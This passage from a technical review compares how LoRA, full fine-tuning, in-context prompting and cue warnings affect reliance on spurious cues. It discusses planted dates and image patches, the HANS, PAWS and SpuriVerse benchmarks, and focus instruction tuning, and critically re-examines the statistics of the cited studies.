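| OpenELM-3B | 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |

(The figure of 11.61 for Arctic-embed-l is an average over three positions of the date. The 11.54 given earlier is for dates at the end.)

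For the three smaller models, full fine-tuning does about as well as LoRA at rank 64 or somewhat better, and far better than LoRA at rank 1. For the two 3-billion-weight models, it does much worse than LoRA at any rank tested. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably protect against a planted cue, and these results don't show that LoRA is especially vulnerable. Full fine-tuning also seems to allow the shortcuts that Sekhsaria and colleagues, in their abstract, say LoRA "opens the door" to.

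The comparison is also less exact than it looks in the table, because the thesis doesn't state how heavy the injection was in the full fine-tuning runs. If half of the positive reviews had dates, OpenELM-3B's gap of 14.79 would mean the dates raised accuracy on those reviews by 59 points. Without dates, the model would have got at most 41% right, which is worse than guessing, and Llama-3.2-3B would have got at most 75% right.

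Such poor results suggest that the training settings may not have suited the larger models. The thesis gives a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA on the small models. If the full fine-tuning runs used the same rate, it may have been too high for a model with 3 billion weights. Testing several learning rates and training seeds, and reporting the clean accuracies next to the gaps, would help show whether the large gaps come from full fine-tuning itself.

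DoRA is a variant of LoRA that separates each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction. It trains the lengths directly and uses a low-rank update for the directions. Mateos Salles tried it on the two Arctic models to see whether the problem was specific to ordinary LoRA. These are the IMDB results.

| Injection | Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
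| Heavy | Arctic-embed-xs | 14.34 | 6.66 | 6.16 | 6.18 |
| Heavy | Arctic-embed-l | 6.32 | 4.46 | 4.03 | 3.81 |
| Light | Arctic-embed-xs | 2.23 | 6.50 | 6.26 | 5.74 |
| Light | Arctic-embed-l | 5.34 | 3.94 | 3.80 | 3.60 |

DoRA's gaps under heavy injection are smaller than LoRA's, especially at rank 1. This may be because the trainable lengths give DoRA extra capacity, which matters most when the rank is low. At rank 64 the two methods differ by less than a point, so DoRA offers little protection beyond what a higher LoRA rank provides.

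The DoRA results also give only limited support to the claim that a higher rank widens the gap under light injection and narrows it under heavy injection. Across all four data sets, the gap under light injection is larger at rank 64 than at rank 1 in five of eight cases, and the gap under heavy injection is smaller in only four of eight. On IMDB under light injection, the gap grows with rank for the smaller model but shrinks for the larger one.

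### The same test on images

Mateos Salles next applied the protocol to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships. The cue is a patch added to the image, with a different patch for each class. The table gives gaps for CLIP's image encoder alone when all ten classes have patches. A linear probe leaves the encoder frozen and trains only a simple classifier on its output.

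| Share of images with a patch | LoRA, rank 64 | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 87.8 | 16.7 |

At 75%, a gap of 4.0 means that the patches raise accuracy on the affected images by 5.3 points, although the thesis calls the encoder fairly robust up to that level. If the model gets about 94% of clean images right, the patches are correcting nearly all of its errors. The collapse at 100% is understandable, because every training image then has a patch and the model does not have to learn what a dog looks like.

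The difference between LoRA and the linear probe at 100% is more informative, because both could have solved the training task using the patches, but LoRA lost far more accuracy when the patches were absent. Retraining the encoder seems to have replaced useful information about the objects, much of which the frozen encoder kept.

When CLIP used both its image encoder and its text encoder, the gap was usually below 0.1 points, even when every image in the chosen class had a patch. The thesis attributes this to CLIP's contrastive training, which moves each image closer to its own caption and away from other captions. On this account, relying on the patch would pull the image away from its caption, because captions such as "An image of a dog" don't mention the patch.

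It isn't clear why it would. If every dog picture has the same patch, moving anything with that patch towards the dog caption makes the training pairs match better. A simpler explanation is that the complete CLIP model can already classify these pictures by comparing them with captions, so the patch helps it little. The image encoder alone has no captions and must learn its classifier from the patched pictures. CLIP's learning rate was also only a tenth of that used for the small language models, so fine-tuning may have changed it very little.

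### Planted cues in worked examples

Mateos Salles also planted cues in the worked examples of a prompt for Phi-3.5-vision, which processes images with a CLIP encoder and outputs text. The experiment again used CIFAR-10 and varied both whether the examples contained the cue and whether the test images did. Examples with the cue had a patch in the picture and a matching token in the caption.

With clean examples, adding patches to the test images lowered accuracy by 0 to 6 points. The model had no reason to associate a patch with a class, so this condition measures the harm done by the patch itself. When the examples had patches too, accuracy still tended to be lower on patched test images than on clean ones, though the patches should have helped if the model had learned which patch went with which class. The thesis concludes that Phi-3.5-vision doesn't readily learn the shortcut from examples.

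A negative gap doesn't prove that conclusion, though it may well be right. The patch also covers part of the image. If hiding the object lowers accuracy by 6 points and the class cue raises it by 4, the net change is −2 points even though the model is using the cue. A fair test compares the drop with patched in-context examples to the drop with clean ones. A more direct test would be to put the dog patch on an image of a ship and count how often the model answers "dog".

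The changes reported for clean examples are all whole percentage points, so the test may have used only about 100 images, in which case a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The model also had to learn up to ten different patches from the examples in its prompt, whereas the language models had to learn only that a date marks one class. *SpurAudio* found that background noise in a handful of labelled recordings could mislead sound classifiers, so we can't yet conclude that cues in examples are harmless.

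These results also don't show how in-context learning ranks against LoRA or full fine-tuning. The LoRA and full fine-tuning results for text come from language models with dates, countries and tags in their training data, while the in-context results come from a vision-language model with coloured patches in its prompt. The Arctic models can't be tested with in-context examples because they turn texts into vectors instead of generating answers, but Llama-3-8B can. An experimenter could give it a prompt with several dated positive reviews and undated negative ones, then ask it to classify a negative review with a date. The experimenter could give the same test review to two copies of the model trained on reviews with the same pattern, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA.

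## Fine-tuned and prompted models on challenge sets

The planted-cue experiments can't show whether prompting or fine-tuning is more robust, but other researchers have compared the two on challenge sets, whose cues come from ordinary task data. Early comparisons favoured prompting, but the prompted models were much larger than the fine-tuned ones. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to the same models and found that fine-tuning usually did at least as well.

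### Word overlap as a cue

HANS and PAWS both test whether a model relies on the words two sentences share. In MNLI, a natural language inference data set, a sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it, so a model can do well by treating overlap as a sign of entailment. HANS contains pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, the model has to judge whether "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the core feature is who paid whom, so the correct answer is no.

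Half of HANS consists of pairs like this one, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and on the other half it gives the right one. A model that relies entirely on overlap therefore scores 0% on the first half, 100% on the second and 50% overall. A model with an overall score in the low fifties may still rely on overlap almost completely.

PAWS tests whether models rely on word overlap when comparing pairs of questions from the website Quora. "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and "Who pays for Obama's campaigning for Hillary?" contain the same words but ask different things. A model trained on QQP, the standard collection of Quora questions, may label them as duplicates.

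### Fine-tuned RoBERTa against prompted LLaMA

Weber and colleagues used both sets to compare fine-tuned and prompted models. The fine-tuned models were two sizes of RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, QQP or SQuAD (a set of questions about Wikipedia passages). The prompted models were LLaMA, a family from Meta with 7 to 65 billion weights, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA further trained with LoRA to follow instructions. Each prompt included about five labelled examples from the same data sets.

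Every model was then tested on a standard set and at least one challenge set. The challenge sets were HANS and ANLI for inference, PAWS for Quora questions, and three sets for SQuAD, including adversarial QA. Only some of these target a known cue. ANLI, for instance, contains examples that people wrote to make earlier models fail, so a low score on it could have many causes.

The team plotted each model's challenge score, y, against its standard score, x, after adjusting both for chance. They then fitted a straight line through the origin to each group of models:

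y = βx, where β = Σxy / Σx²

The line passes through the origin because a model that only guesses should be at chance on both tests. The slope is the share of the models' gains on the standard test that carries over to the challenge test, so 1 means all of it and 0 means none. On all three tasks, the prompted models' slopes were significantly closer to 1 than RoBERTa's, and Alpaca did slightly better than LLaMA.

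A steeper slope doesn't mean higher accuracy on the challenge set. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 85% on a standard test with two labels, a prompted model scores 65%, and both score 60% on the challenge set. After subtracting 50 points for chance, the slope is 10/35, or 0.29, for the fine-tuned model and 10/15, or 0.67, for the prompted model, which makes the prompted model look far more robust. This matters here because the prompted models had lower scores overall.

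The challenge sets may also simply be harder, which would lower the slope even for a model that ignores the cue. To remove this effect, Weber and colleagues kept the challenge test fixed and compared models adapted to standard data with models whose adaptation data included challenge examples. In this comparison, a slope of 1 means that the choice of data made no difference. RoBERTa's slopes stayed well below 1, but most of the prompted models' slopes moved closer to 1, so part of the prompted models' earlier shortfall came from harder test items.

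In a further analysis of the prompted models, the adaptation data had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.72), but model size had a very large effect. If the runs were split evenly between the two kinds of data, the published figures imply an average accuracy difference of about 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

### What the slopes leave open

The swap removes differences in test difficulty but not the differences between the two groups of models. The largest LLaMA has nearly 200 times as many weights as the larger RoBERTa, and its architecture and pretraining data also differ. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on thousands of examples, while LLaMA's prompt contained five. ANLI also includes items selected to fool some of the same fine-tuned models, which puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage on that set. Weber and colleagues acknowledge all this, say the comparison is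 not "fair", and refer readers to Mosbach and colleagues for a fair one.

The swap also let RoBERTa learn much more about what challenge items look like than the prompted models could, because a fifth of its new training data came from the challenge sets, while the prompts held only five examples. RoBERTa's low slope may partly reflect this practice, as well as the loss of a cue.

A model that ignored its examples would have a slope of exactly 1 in the swap test, whatever cues it had picked up in pretraining. LLaMA and Alpaca don't ignore their examples entirely, since the larger models did worse in a later experiment when the examples came from another task. The swap test measures sensitivity to the adaptation data, and a prompted model can be insensitive to five examples while still relying on word overlap. Accuracy on the misleading half of HANS would be better evidence of whether it relies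 on word overlap.

### The same models under both methods

Mosbach and colleagues used OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same data. At each size, they compared fine-tuning all the weights on 16 examples with putting 16 examples in the prompt, and repeated this with ten random draws of examples. The examples came from MNLI (without its "neutral" label) or from RTE, a smaller inference data set. As the challenge set, they used the part of HANS in which the second sentence rearranges words from the first.

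Fine-tuning made 40 passes over the 16 examples and produced a series of saved models, or checkpoints. The team reported results for the checkpoint that scored best on ordinary test data and for the one that scored best on HANS. The table gives fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points.

| Weights | RTE, checkpoint chosen on RTE | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen on MNLI | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
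|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The prompted model's lead is much larger when the fine-tuned model is smaller. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model beats a fine-tuned model with 350 million parameters, about the size of RoBERTa-large, by 9 points with RTE and 7 with MNLI. It beats a fine-tuned model of its own size by only 2 points with RTE and ties with it with MNLI. Much of prompting's apparent advantage in earlier studies could therefore have come from model size.

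Fine-tuning's large leads in the middle of the table are weak evidence that it is more robust than prompting. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 60.5% on HANS, and the published differences imply that every prompted model up to 6.7 billion parameters scored about 50%, which is chance. A fine-tuned model that scored 62% therefore led those models by 12 points. The robustness of prompting can be measured only in models that can do the task from a prompt, which here means mainly the largest.

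Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning for the 30-billion-parameter model on both ordinary and challenge data. Their table supports the claim about challenge data only if the developer uses the HANS challenge set to choose the checkpoint. On ordinary MNLI data, the prompted model scored 6 or 10 points higher than the fine-tuned model, depending on the checkpoint.

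Using HANS in this way has some justification. In three runs with the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 50 HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set, and a developer who knows about the cue could collect 50 such examples. But this requires knowing about the cue, and the developer could also use the examples to choose a better prompt.

Results also varied widely between draws. With MNLI examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on HANS but reached 72.3% in its best run, and only four runs in ten did well. Its average on MNLI was 71.4%. Subtracting chance (50%) from both averages and dividing the HANS result by the MNLI result, as in the slopes above, gives 6.7/21.4, or 0.31. The same calculation with RTE examples gives 0.90. In-context learning can therefore look fragile or robust on HANS, depending on which dataset the examples come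 from.

Results on PAWS couldn't distinguish between the methods. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% on it, while always giving the more common answer would score 71.8%. On QQP, the standard set, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving that set's more common answer.

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another model family, whose models were all trained on the same data. With the checkpoint chosen on RTE, fine-tuning's lead over prompting on HANS was 2, 5, 0, 8 and 6 points as model size rose from 410 million to 12 billion weights. The result is therefore not limited to OPT.

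They also tried LoRA, fine-tuning OPT models on 16 RTE examples and choosing checkpoints by their HANS scores. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on both RTE and HANS, and both improved with model size. This is one of the cleaner comparisons of the two methods because the model, data and challenge set were the same. But a model can learn little from 16 examples about how often word overlap goes with entailment, so a difference between the methods might appear only with more data.

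### Does more training data increase reliance on the cue?

Fine-tuning on more data can make a model rely more heavily on word overlap. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) first tested RoBERTa-large without any labelled examples. They joined each pair of sentences into a single text with a gap between them, and took the model's answer to be whichever of "yes", "maybe" or "no" it gave the highest probability in the gap. They then fine-tuned the model in the same format on 16 to 512 examples per label. The first four rows of the table use this format.

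| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| The same, with a penalty for changing weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| The same, with the first 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning with a new output layer instead of the prompt | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 |

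(The MNLI and HANS columns give accuracy in per cent. The other two give F1, a score that combines how many of the model's positive answers are correct with how many positive cases it finds.)

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on MNLI by 33 points and lowered it on HANS by 8. The fall on HANS came from a drastic change in behaviour. On items where one sentence rearranges the other's words, accuracy reached 100% when word overlap gave the right answer and fell below 10% when it didn't, so the fine-tuned model was following word overlap almost every time.

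Utama and colleagues interpret this as forgetting. On their account, pretraining had taught the model enough about grammar to tell who paid whom, and fine-tuning on data with few counterexamples overwrote some of that knowledge. They tested the idea by adding a penalty to the training objective:

(λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight during fine-tuning, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty recovered more than 5 of the 8 points lost on HANS and reduced MNLI accuracy by less than 2 points. On PAWS it recovered only a third of the loss. Freezing the first 18 layers recovered even more on HANS but reduced MNLI accuracy by 8 points. It also worsened results on a third challenge set, which scrambles comparisons such as "the woman is more cheerful than the man".

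LoRA may not have the same benefit, even though it leaves the original weights frozen. A low-rank update can still be large, and it may need only one direction to capture a cue as simple as word overlap.

Mosbach and colleagues found the opposite trend in larger models. As they increased the number of examples to 128, the smallest OPT models improved on ordinary data while their HANS accuracy stayed low, but the larger ones improved on both. They attribute the disagreement to size, since RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million weights. Size is a plausible explanation, but the studies also differ in architecture and amount of data, and OPT might begin to decline with 512 examples per label.

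Many of the fine-tuned OPT models scored higher on HANS than on the data set they were trained on. HANS uses short sentences and simple vocabulary, so it may be the easier test for a model that handles grammar well. In that case, comparing the two scores would overstate the model's robustness.

### Question answering without a manipulated cue

In the largest comparison of adaptation methods, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. All the models were adapted to SQuAD, except those that got no examples. The team then tested them on 15 other data sets, with passages from sources such as Reddit, Amazon reviews and medical articles.

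They measured effective robustness, which asks whether a model does better on the new data than its SQuAD score predicts:

effective robustness = average score on the new data − score expected of a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score

The expected score comes from a trend fitted to the fully fine-tuned models. If those that score 80 on SQuAD typically score 55 on another test set, a model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 60 on the other set has an effective robustness of 5 points. Unlike the raw drop in accuracy, this measure doesn't favour a model just because its SQuAD score is low.

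Prompting was more robust than fine-tuning, with or without examples in the prompt. LoRA and the other parameter-efficient methods were not noticeably more or less robust than full fine-tuning. For GPT-type models fine-tuned to generate the answer, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

A developer might still prefer fine-tuning. The best model on SQuAD was fully fine-tuned and scored more than 10 points above the best in-context model on that data set's familiar questions. The two models scored about the same on the unfamiliar questions in the other data sets.

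These results are also weak evidence about spurious cues. A question about a medical article differs from one about a Wikipedia passage in vocabulary, length and difficulty, and Awadalla and colleagues didn't isolate any feature that had stopped predicting the answer. The fine-tuned group also included many types of model that the prompted group lacked. On one data set, built from quiz questions and search results, prompting was more robust only for two of the larger models, GPT-J and OPT-175B.

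Awadalla and colleagues found no strong link between size and robustness in fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models. But the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, and in the OPT experiments, fine-tuning's large gains on HANS mostly appeared above that size.

### The price of prompting

A prompted model's answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a second experiment, Weber and colleagues tested LLaMA and Alpaca on 600 ANLI items under 1,536 combinations of settings, including the model's size, the number of examples, the balance of their labels, and the template (the fixed wording around each item). Accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%.

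The team first tried 15 templates and picked the two best and the two worst. One of the best asks whether a claim is "true, false, or inconclusive", while one of the worst asks whether it is "guaranteed, possible, or impossible". At every model size, switching from a bad template to a good one raised accuracy more than any other factor did.

That ranking is partly a result of the design, because the researchers chose the templates for their extreme results and then compared them with ordinary settings such as two examples or five. In their first experiment, where they didn't select templates in this way, the type of template seems to have had no clear effect. (The analysis lists a p-value of 0.024 for it, but the accompanying F statistic of 1.34 corresponds to about 0.25, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.)

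A better test of how prompt wording affects answers compares two templates that give about the same accuracy. Weber and colleagues also made this comparison and found low agreement between the answers, as measured by Cohen's kappa. The models got similar numbers of items right under both templates, but often different items. Agreement was higher for larger models and models trained to follow instructions.

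The examples themselves mattered less. Raising their number from two to five or balancing their labels gave small gains that weren't statistically significant. Wording the examples differently from the test question did no harm on average. Replacing them with Quora question pairs hurt the larger models, as did showing examples with only one label. Correcting for the model's bias towards certain labels, as earlier work had recommended, lowered average accuracy in all but the smallest models.

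A template surrounds every item with the same wording, so it can't predict the label and isn't a spurious cue. But its effect can be larger than the differences between methods in the HANS experiments, so the result of a comparison that uses one prompt may depend more on that prompt's wording than on the use of prompting. *State of What Art?* (2024) gives an example from a comparison of models on the LMENTRY benchmark. LLaMA-based models match T5-based models when each is given its best instructions, but do worse on average because they do badly with many paraphrases.

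Fine-tuning makes accuracy on ordinary test data depend much less on the template. Utama and colleagues tried four templates on MNLI. Accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 51.1% before fine-tuning, and from 83.9% to 84.4% after fine-tuning on 512 examples per label. On HANS, however, the range grew slightly, from 1.3 points to 3.3. Templates that give nearly the same accuracy on MNLI can therefore produce models that rely on word overlap to different degrees.

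### More recent comparisons on one model

Since 2023, several studies have compared adaptation methods on a single model, but not all manipulate a cue. The FiLoRA and GUIDE papers do, though gaps in their baselines limit what they can show.

Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, compare full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 4 and in-context learning on Google's 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. They measure accuracy and forgetting but do not manipulate any cues. Each method used the same 64 or 128 examples from 13 benchmarks. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did much better than in-context learning on planning puzzles. In-context learning was best at labelling words by their grammatical role with 64 examples, but training had largely caught up at 128.

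To measure forgetting, they trained the model on one of these grammar tasks and tested it on general-knowledge questions. Full fine-tuning on 64 examples reduced its accuracy on those questions to zero, while LoRA left it stable. With 512 examples, however, accuracy fell below 20% even with LoRA.

If models come to rely on word overlap because they forget grammar, as Utama and colleagues propose, a method that forgets less might also resist this spurious cue better. But Bohnet and colleagues tested whether models remember facts, not whether they remember how to tell who paid whom. They included ANLI but used it for both training and testing, so it wasn't a challenge set for a model adapted to other data.

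The training settings may also partly explain full fine-tuning's poor result. Bohnet and colleagues used learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, 10 to 100 times the rate Mosbach and colleagues used for OPT, although the models and software differ. At the lowest rate, Gemma avoided severe forgetting but failed to learn the task. The plots show single runs, and the team deliberately didn't stop training early or select the best checkpoint.

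In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained a small network from scratch to classify birds from labelled examples in its input, and manipulated one cue, the background. They used pictures from Waterbirds, where waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. In the test pictures, the background no longer predicts the type of bird. They did not manipulate the cue in a pretrained language model or test LoRA.

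With ordinary training, the network's worst-group accuracy was about the same with 512 examples in the input as with two, because it had memorised the task in its weights and was not using the examples. It was also clearly less accurate on birds with an unusual background. The swap test can't detect this dependence on the background, because changing the examples would have made no difference to the network.

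To stop the network from memorising the task, Harutyunyan and colleagues then shuffled the numbers that represent each picture, using a new order for every training sequence. The network began to use the examples, but a gap of about 5 points remained between the common and rare groups. To reduce its reliance on the background further, they trained it on sequences in which the background predicted the label among the examples but not in the picture it had to classify. The resulting network matched or beat standard training and GroupDRO, a method that minimises the error in the worst group.

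How robust in-context learning is therefore depends on what earlier training rewarded. This network became robust because its developers knew the cue and built millions of sequences in which following it often led to mistakes. It could still learn new tasks from examples when the tasks had no spurious cues, but it did poorly when they did. Only training on many artificial tasks with different cues produced a network that could handle unfamiliar ones, and even that network became less reliable when the cue was strong and the new data differed from what it had seen.

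## Telling a model to ignore the cue

The prompts in the challenge-set comparisons described the task without mentioning a cue. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a cue could tell it not to, which takes much less work than training. In tests on pictures, a general warning corrected some errors, but models still did far worse on misleading pictures than on ordinary ones. Training corrected more errors, though perhaps partly by teaching a new shortcut. Instructions had stronger effects when the model was also trained with them.

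### How SpuriVerse selects misleading pictures

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tests the warning on SpuriVerse, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Its cues are associations that models learned in pretraining. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because someone in the picture has an umbrella, even though the sun is out.

The team built the set in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
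2. GPT-4o suggested cues that could explain its errors, which gave 1,717 candidates. Human annotators kept 194 of them.
3. For each candidate, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The question and the correct answer stayed the same.
4. The team kept a question if at least one of three models got at least three more pictures right without the cue than with it.

This left 124 questions, each with its own cue. Their original pictures form the anchor set, and the 1,240 generated pictures with the cue form the spurious set. The non-spurious set contains 1,240 questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks.

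The last step does intervene on the cue, but its threshold is low for groups of ten pictures. A model with a 50% chance of getting each picture right, with or without the cue, would pass about 13% of the time. At least one of three such models would pass about 35% of the time if their errors were independent. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have little effect.

### What a warning adds

The team compared three prompts. The direct prompt asks for only the letter of the answer. The chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason step by step first. The cue warning tells the model that the picture may contain spurious features associated with some of the options, and asks it to describe them and then answer without using them. The warning doesn't name the cue, so the model has to find it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

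| Model | Prompt | Anchor | Spurious | Non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 16.13 | 42.90 | 80.48 |
| | Chain of thought | 25.00 | 48.39 | 77.74 |
| | Cue warning | 41.94 | 58.06 | 78.55 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Direct | 35.48 | 29.84 | 69.60 |
| | Chain of thought | 33.06 | 38.23 | 70.48 |
| | Cue warning | 50.00 | 52.50 | 69.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct | 37.90 | 41.77 | 70.24 |
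| | Chain of thought | 37.90 | 48.79 | 74.68 |
| | Cue warning | 51.61 | 56.94 | 72.18 |

Compared with the direct prompt, the warning raised accuracy on the spurious set by 15 points for GPT-4o and Qwen and by 23 for Llama. Some of this gain comes from letting the model reason before it answers, which is not allowed under the direct prompt. Compared with chain of thought, the warning added 8 to 14 points. Even with the warning, all three models did 15 to 20 points worse on the spurious set than on the non-spurious one.

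How much the warning lowers accuracy on the non-spurious set depends on the baseline. The drop seems close to zero against one set of direct-prompt scores, but it is 4 to 8 points against those from the paper's main evaluation (82.74% for GPT-4o, 73.06% for Llama and 79.76% for Qwen). Llama's direct-prompt score on the spurious set was also much higher in the main evaluation (42.58%), and using that score would cut its gain from the warning from 23 points to 10. The paper doesn't explain why the direct-prompt scores differ.

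GPT-4o's results on the anchor set need careful interpretation because the anchors are questions it had already answered wrongly. Random guessing would score 40.7%, so many of the questions must have only two options. On those, any change to GPT-4o's original answer makes it correct. If GPT-4o had changed its answers indiscriminately, it would also have lost many correct answers on the non-spurious set, and that didn't happen. But it may change its answers mainly on questions that are hard for it.

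Pictures that pose the same questions without the cue would have been a better control. The team had already generated them, but the prompting results don't include them. If the warning raised accuracy equally on pictures with and without the cue, it would be helping the models look more carefully in general. A larger gain on the pictures with the cue would be evidence that the warning reduces reliance on the cue.

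The order of the answer options also matters, because option B is correct for more than 60% of the SpuriVerse questions. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found this imbalance in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* and shuffled the options before testing. Chain of thought then raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 37.50% to 47.42% but left Llama-3.2-11B's almost unchanged (39.76% and 38.87%). The researchers didn't test a cue warning, so its effect on the shuffled questions is unknown.

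Newer models have since replaced all three models in the prompting test. The main evaluation included o3 and o4-mini, two later OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. Without a warning, they scored 50.00% and 51.45% on the spurious set, slightly above GPT-4o with chain of thought and below GPT-4o with the warning. A warning may help less with models that already reason by default, but neither o3 nor o4-mini was tested with one.

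### Training on misleading pictures

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* also tests whether training can teach a model to resist cues in general. The team trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B using LoRA at rank 16, with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits each. They did not try full fine-tuning. They used 70% of the cues for training, 10% for choosing a checkpoint and 20% for testing, and repeated this with five different splits. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent for Llama, then Qwen.

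| Training data | Anchor (new cues) | Spurious (new cues) | Non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 / 35.2 | 39.2 / 41.9 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Non-spurious | 48.8 / 34.4 | 51.4 / 38.2 | 71.2 / 79.8 |
| Anchor | 59.2 / 45.6 | 60.5 / 45.1 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Spurious | 80.0 / 78.4 | 79.1 / 75.6 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
| Spurious and non-spurious | 71.2 / 64.8 | 68.9 / 64.6 | 64.7 / 74.5 |

Training on the spurious set roughly doubled accuracy on anchors whose cues the models had not seen in training, a far larger gain than the warning produced. But accuracy on non-spurious questions fell by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Mixing non-spurious questions into the training data made both the gain and the drop smaller.

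The team suggests that the models learned to avoid shortcuts and attend to the whole scene. Two simpler rules could also explain much of the result. The models may have learned to favour option B, since always answering B would score over 60% on the full set and the team doesn't report shuffling the options before training. They may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually wrong because every training question in the spurious set comes from an error by GPT-4o. Either rule would work on new cues and fail on ordinary questions, which is the pattern in the table.

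The "new" cues held out of training probably also resemble some cues in the training data, because about 70% of all the cues belong to two of the paper's six categories: objects that often appear together, and a dominant object that draws attention from the relevant one. Shuffling the options, holding out whole categories and testing on the generated pictures without the cue would help show what the models learned.

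Ordinary training data doesn't seem to help much. Training on non-spurious questions improved Llama's results on the spurious set by 12 points but slightly worsened Qwen's. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on their own questions, its score on the shuffled SpuriVerse questions fell from 37.50% to 34.84%.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries a more targeted kind of training on newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In one version, it divides pictures by whether they show an object and whether they show the background that usually accompanies it. LoRA training then reinforces correct answers about objects without their usual background. It also lowers the probability of reporting an object when only the background is there:

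total loss = loss on pictures to retain + λ × loss on pictures to forget

The constant λ sets how strongly the model has to forget. Unlike the SpuriVerse training data, this gives the model both examples where the obvious answer is right and examples where it is wrong. The paper reports that cue-driven errors fell and that overall performance was preserved or improved in most tests. Newer models still make these errors, but it is unclear how much a warning would help.

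### Training a model to obey the instruction

A developer can also train a model to follow instructions about which features to use, as FiLoRA does with its gates. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) do this without gates and call it focus instruction tuning (FIT). They put the instructions in the model's ordinary input and train with plain LoRA at rank 16.

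As in FiLoRA, the label that the model has to produce depends on the instruction. Let y be the true label and y_s the label associated with the cue in the input. The training target is

target = y_s, if the instruction is to focus on the cue

target = y, otherwise

"Otherwise" covers prompts that tell the model to focus on the core feature or ignore the cue, and prompts with no focus instruction. For example, Lamb and colleagues associated each genre of text in MNLI with one label, such as fiction with "neutral". If the first of two sentences from a work of fiction implies the second, the model should answer "neutral" when told to focus on genre and "entailment" when told to ignore it.

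The strength of a cue is measured by its predictivity, the probability that the true label is y_s when the cue is present. In the training data this was 1/3, which is chance for three labels. In the first three test sets it was 1/3, 0.9 and 0.1. In the fourth it was 0.9 again, but the genres were assigned to different labels. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target, averaged over the four test sets.

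| Method | Ignore genre: Llama | Mistral | Vicuna | Use genre: Llama | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 68.2 | 71.6 | 57.3 | 37.0 | 36.2 | 33.4 |
| Prompt with four examples | 63.6 | 68.7 | 30.1 | 35.1 | 37.0 | 19.5 |
| LoRA on true labels | 87.9 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 35.2 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| LoRA on FIT's labels, without the instructions | 72.0 | 72.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
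| FIT | 86.5 | 87.8 | 78.1 | 92.9 | 96.3 | 89.4 |

(The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B.)

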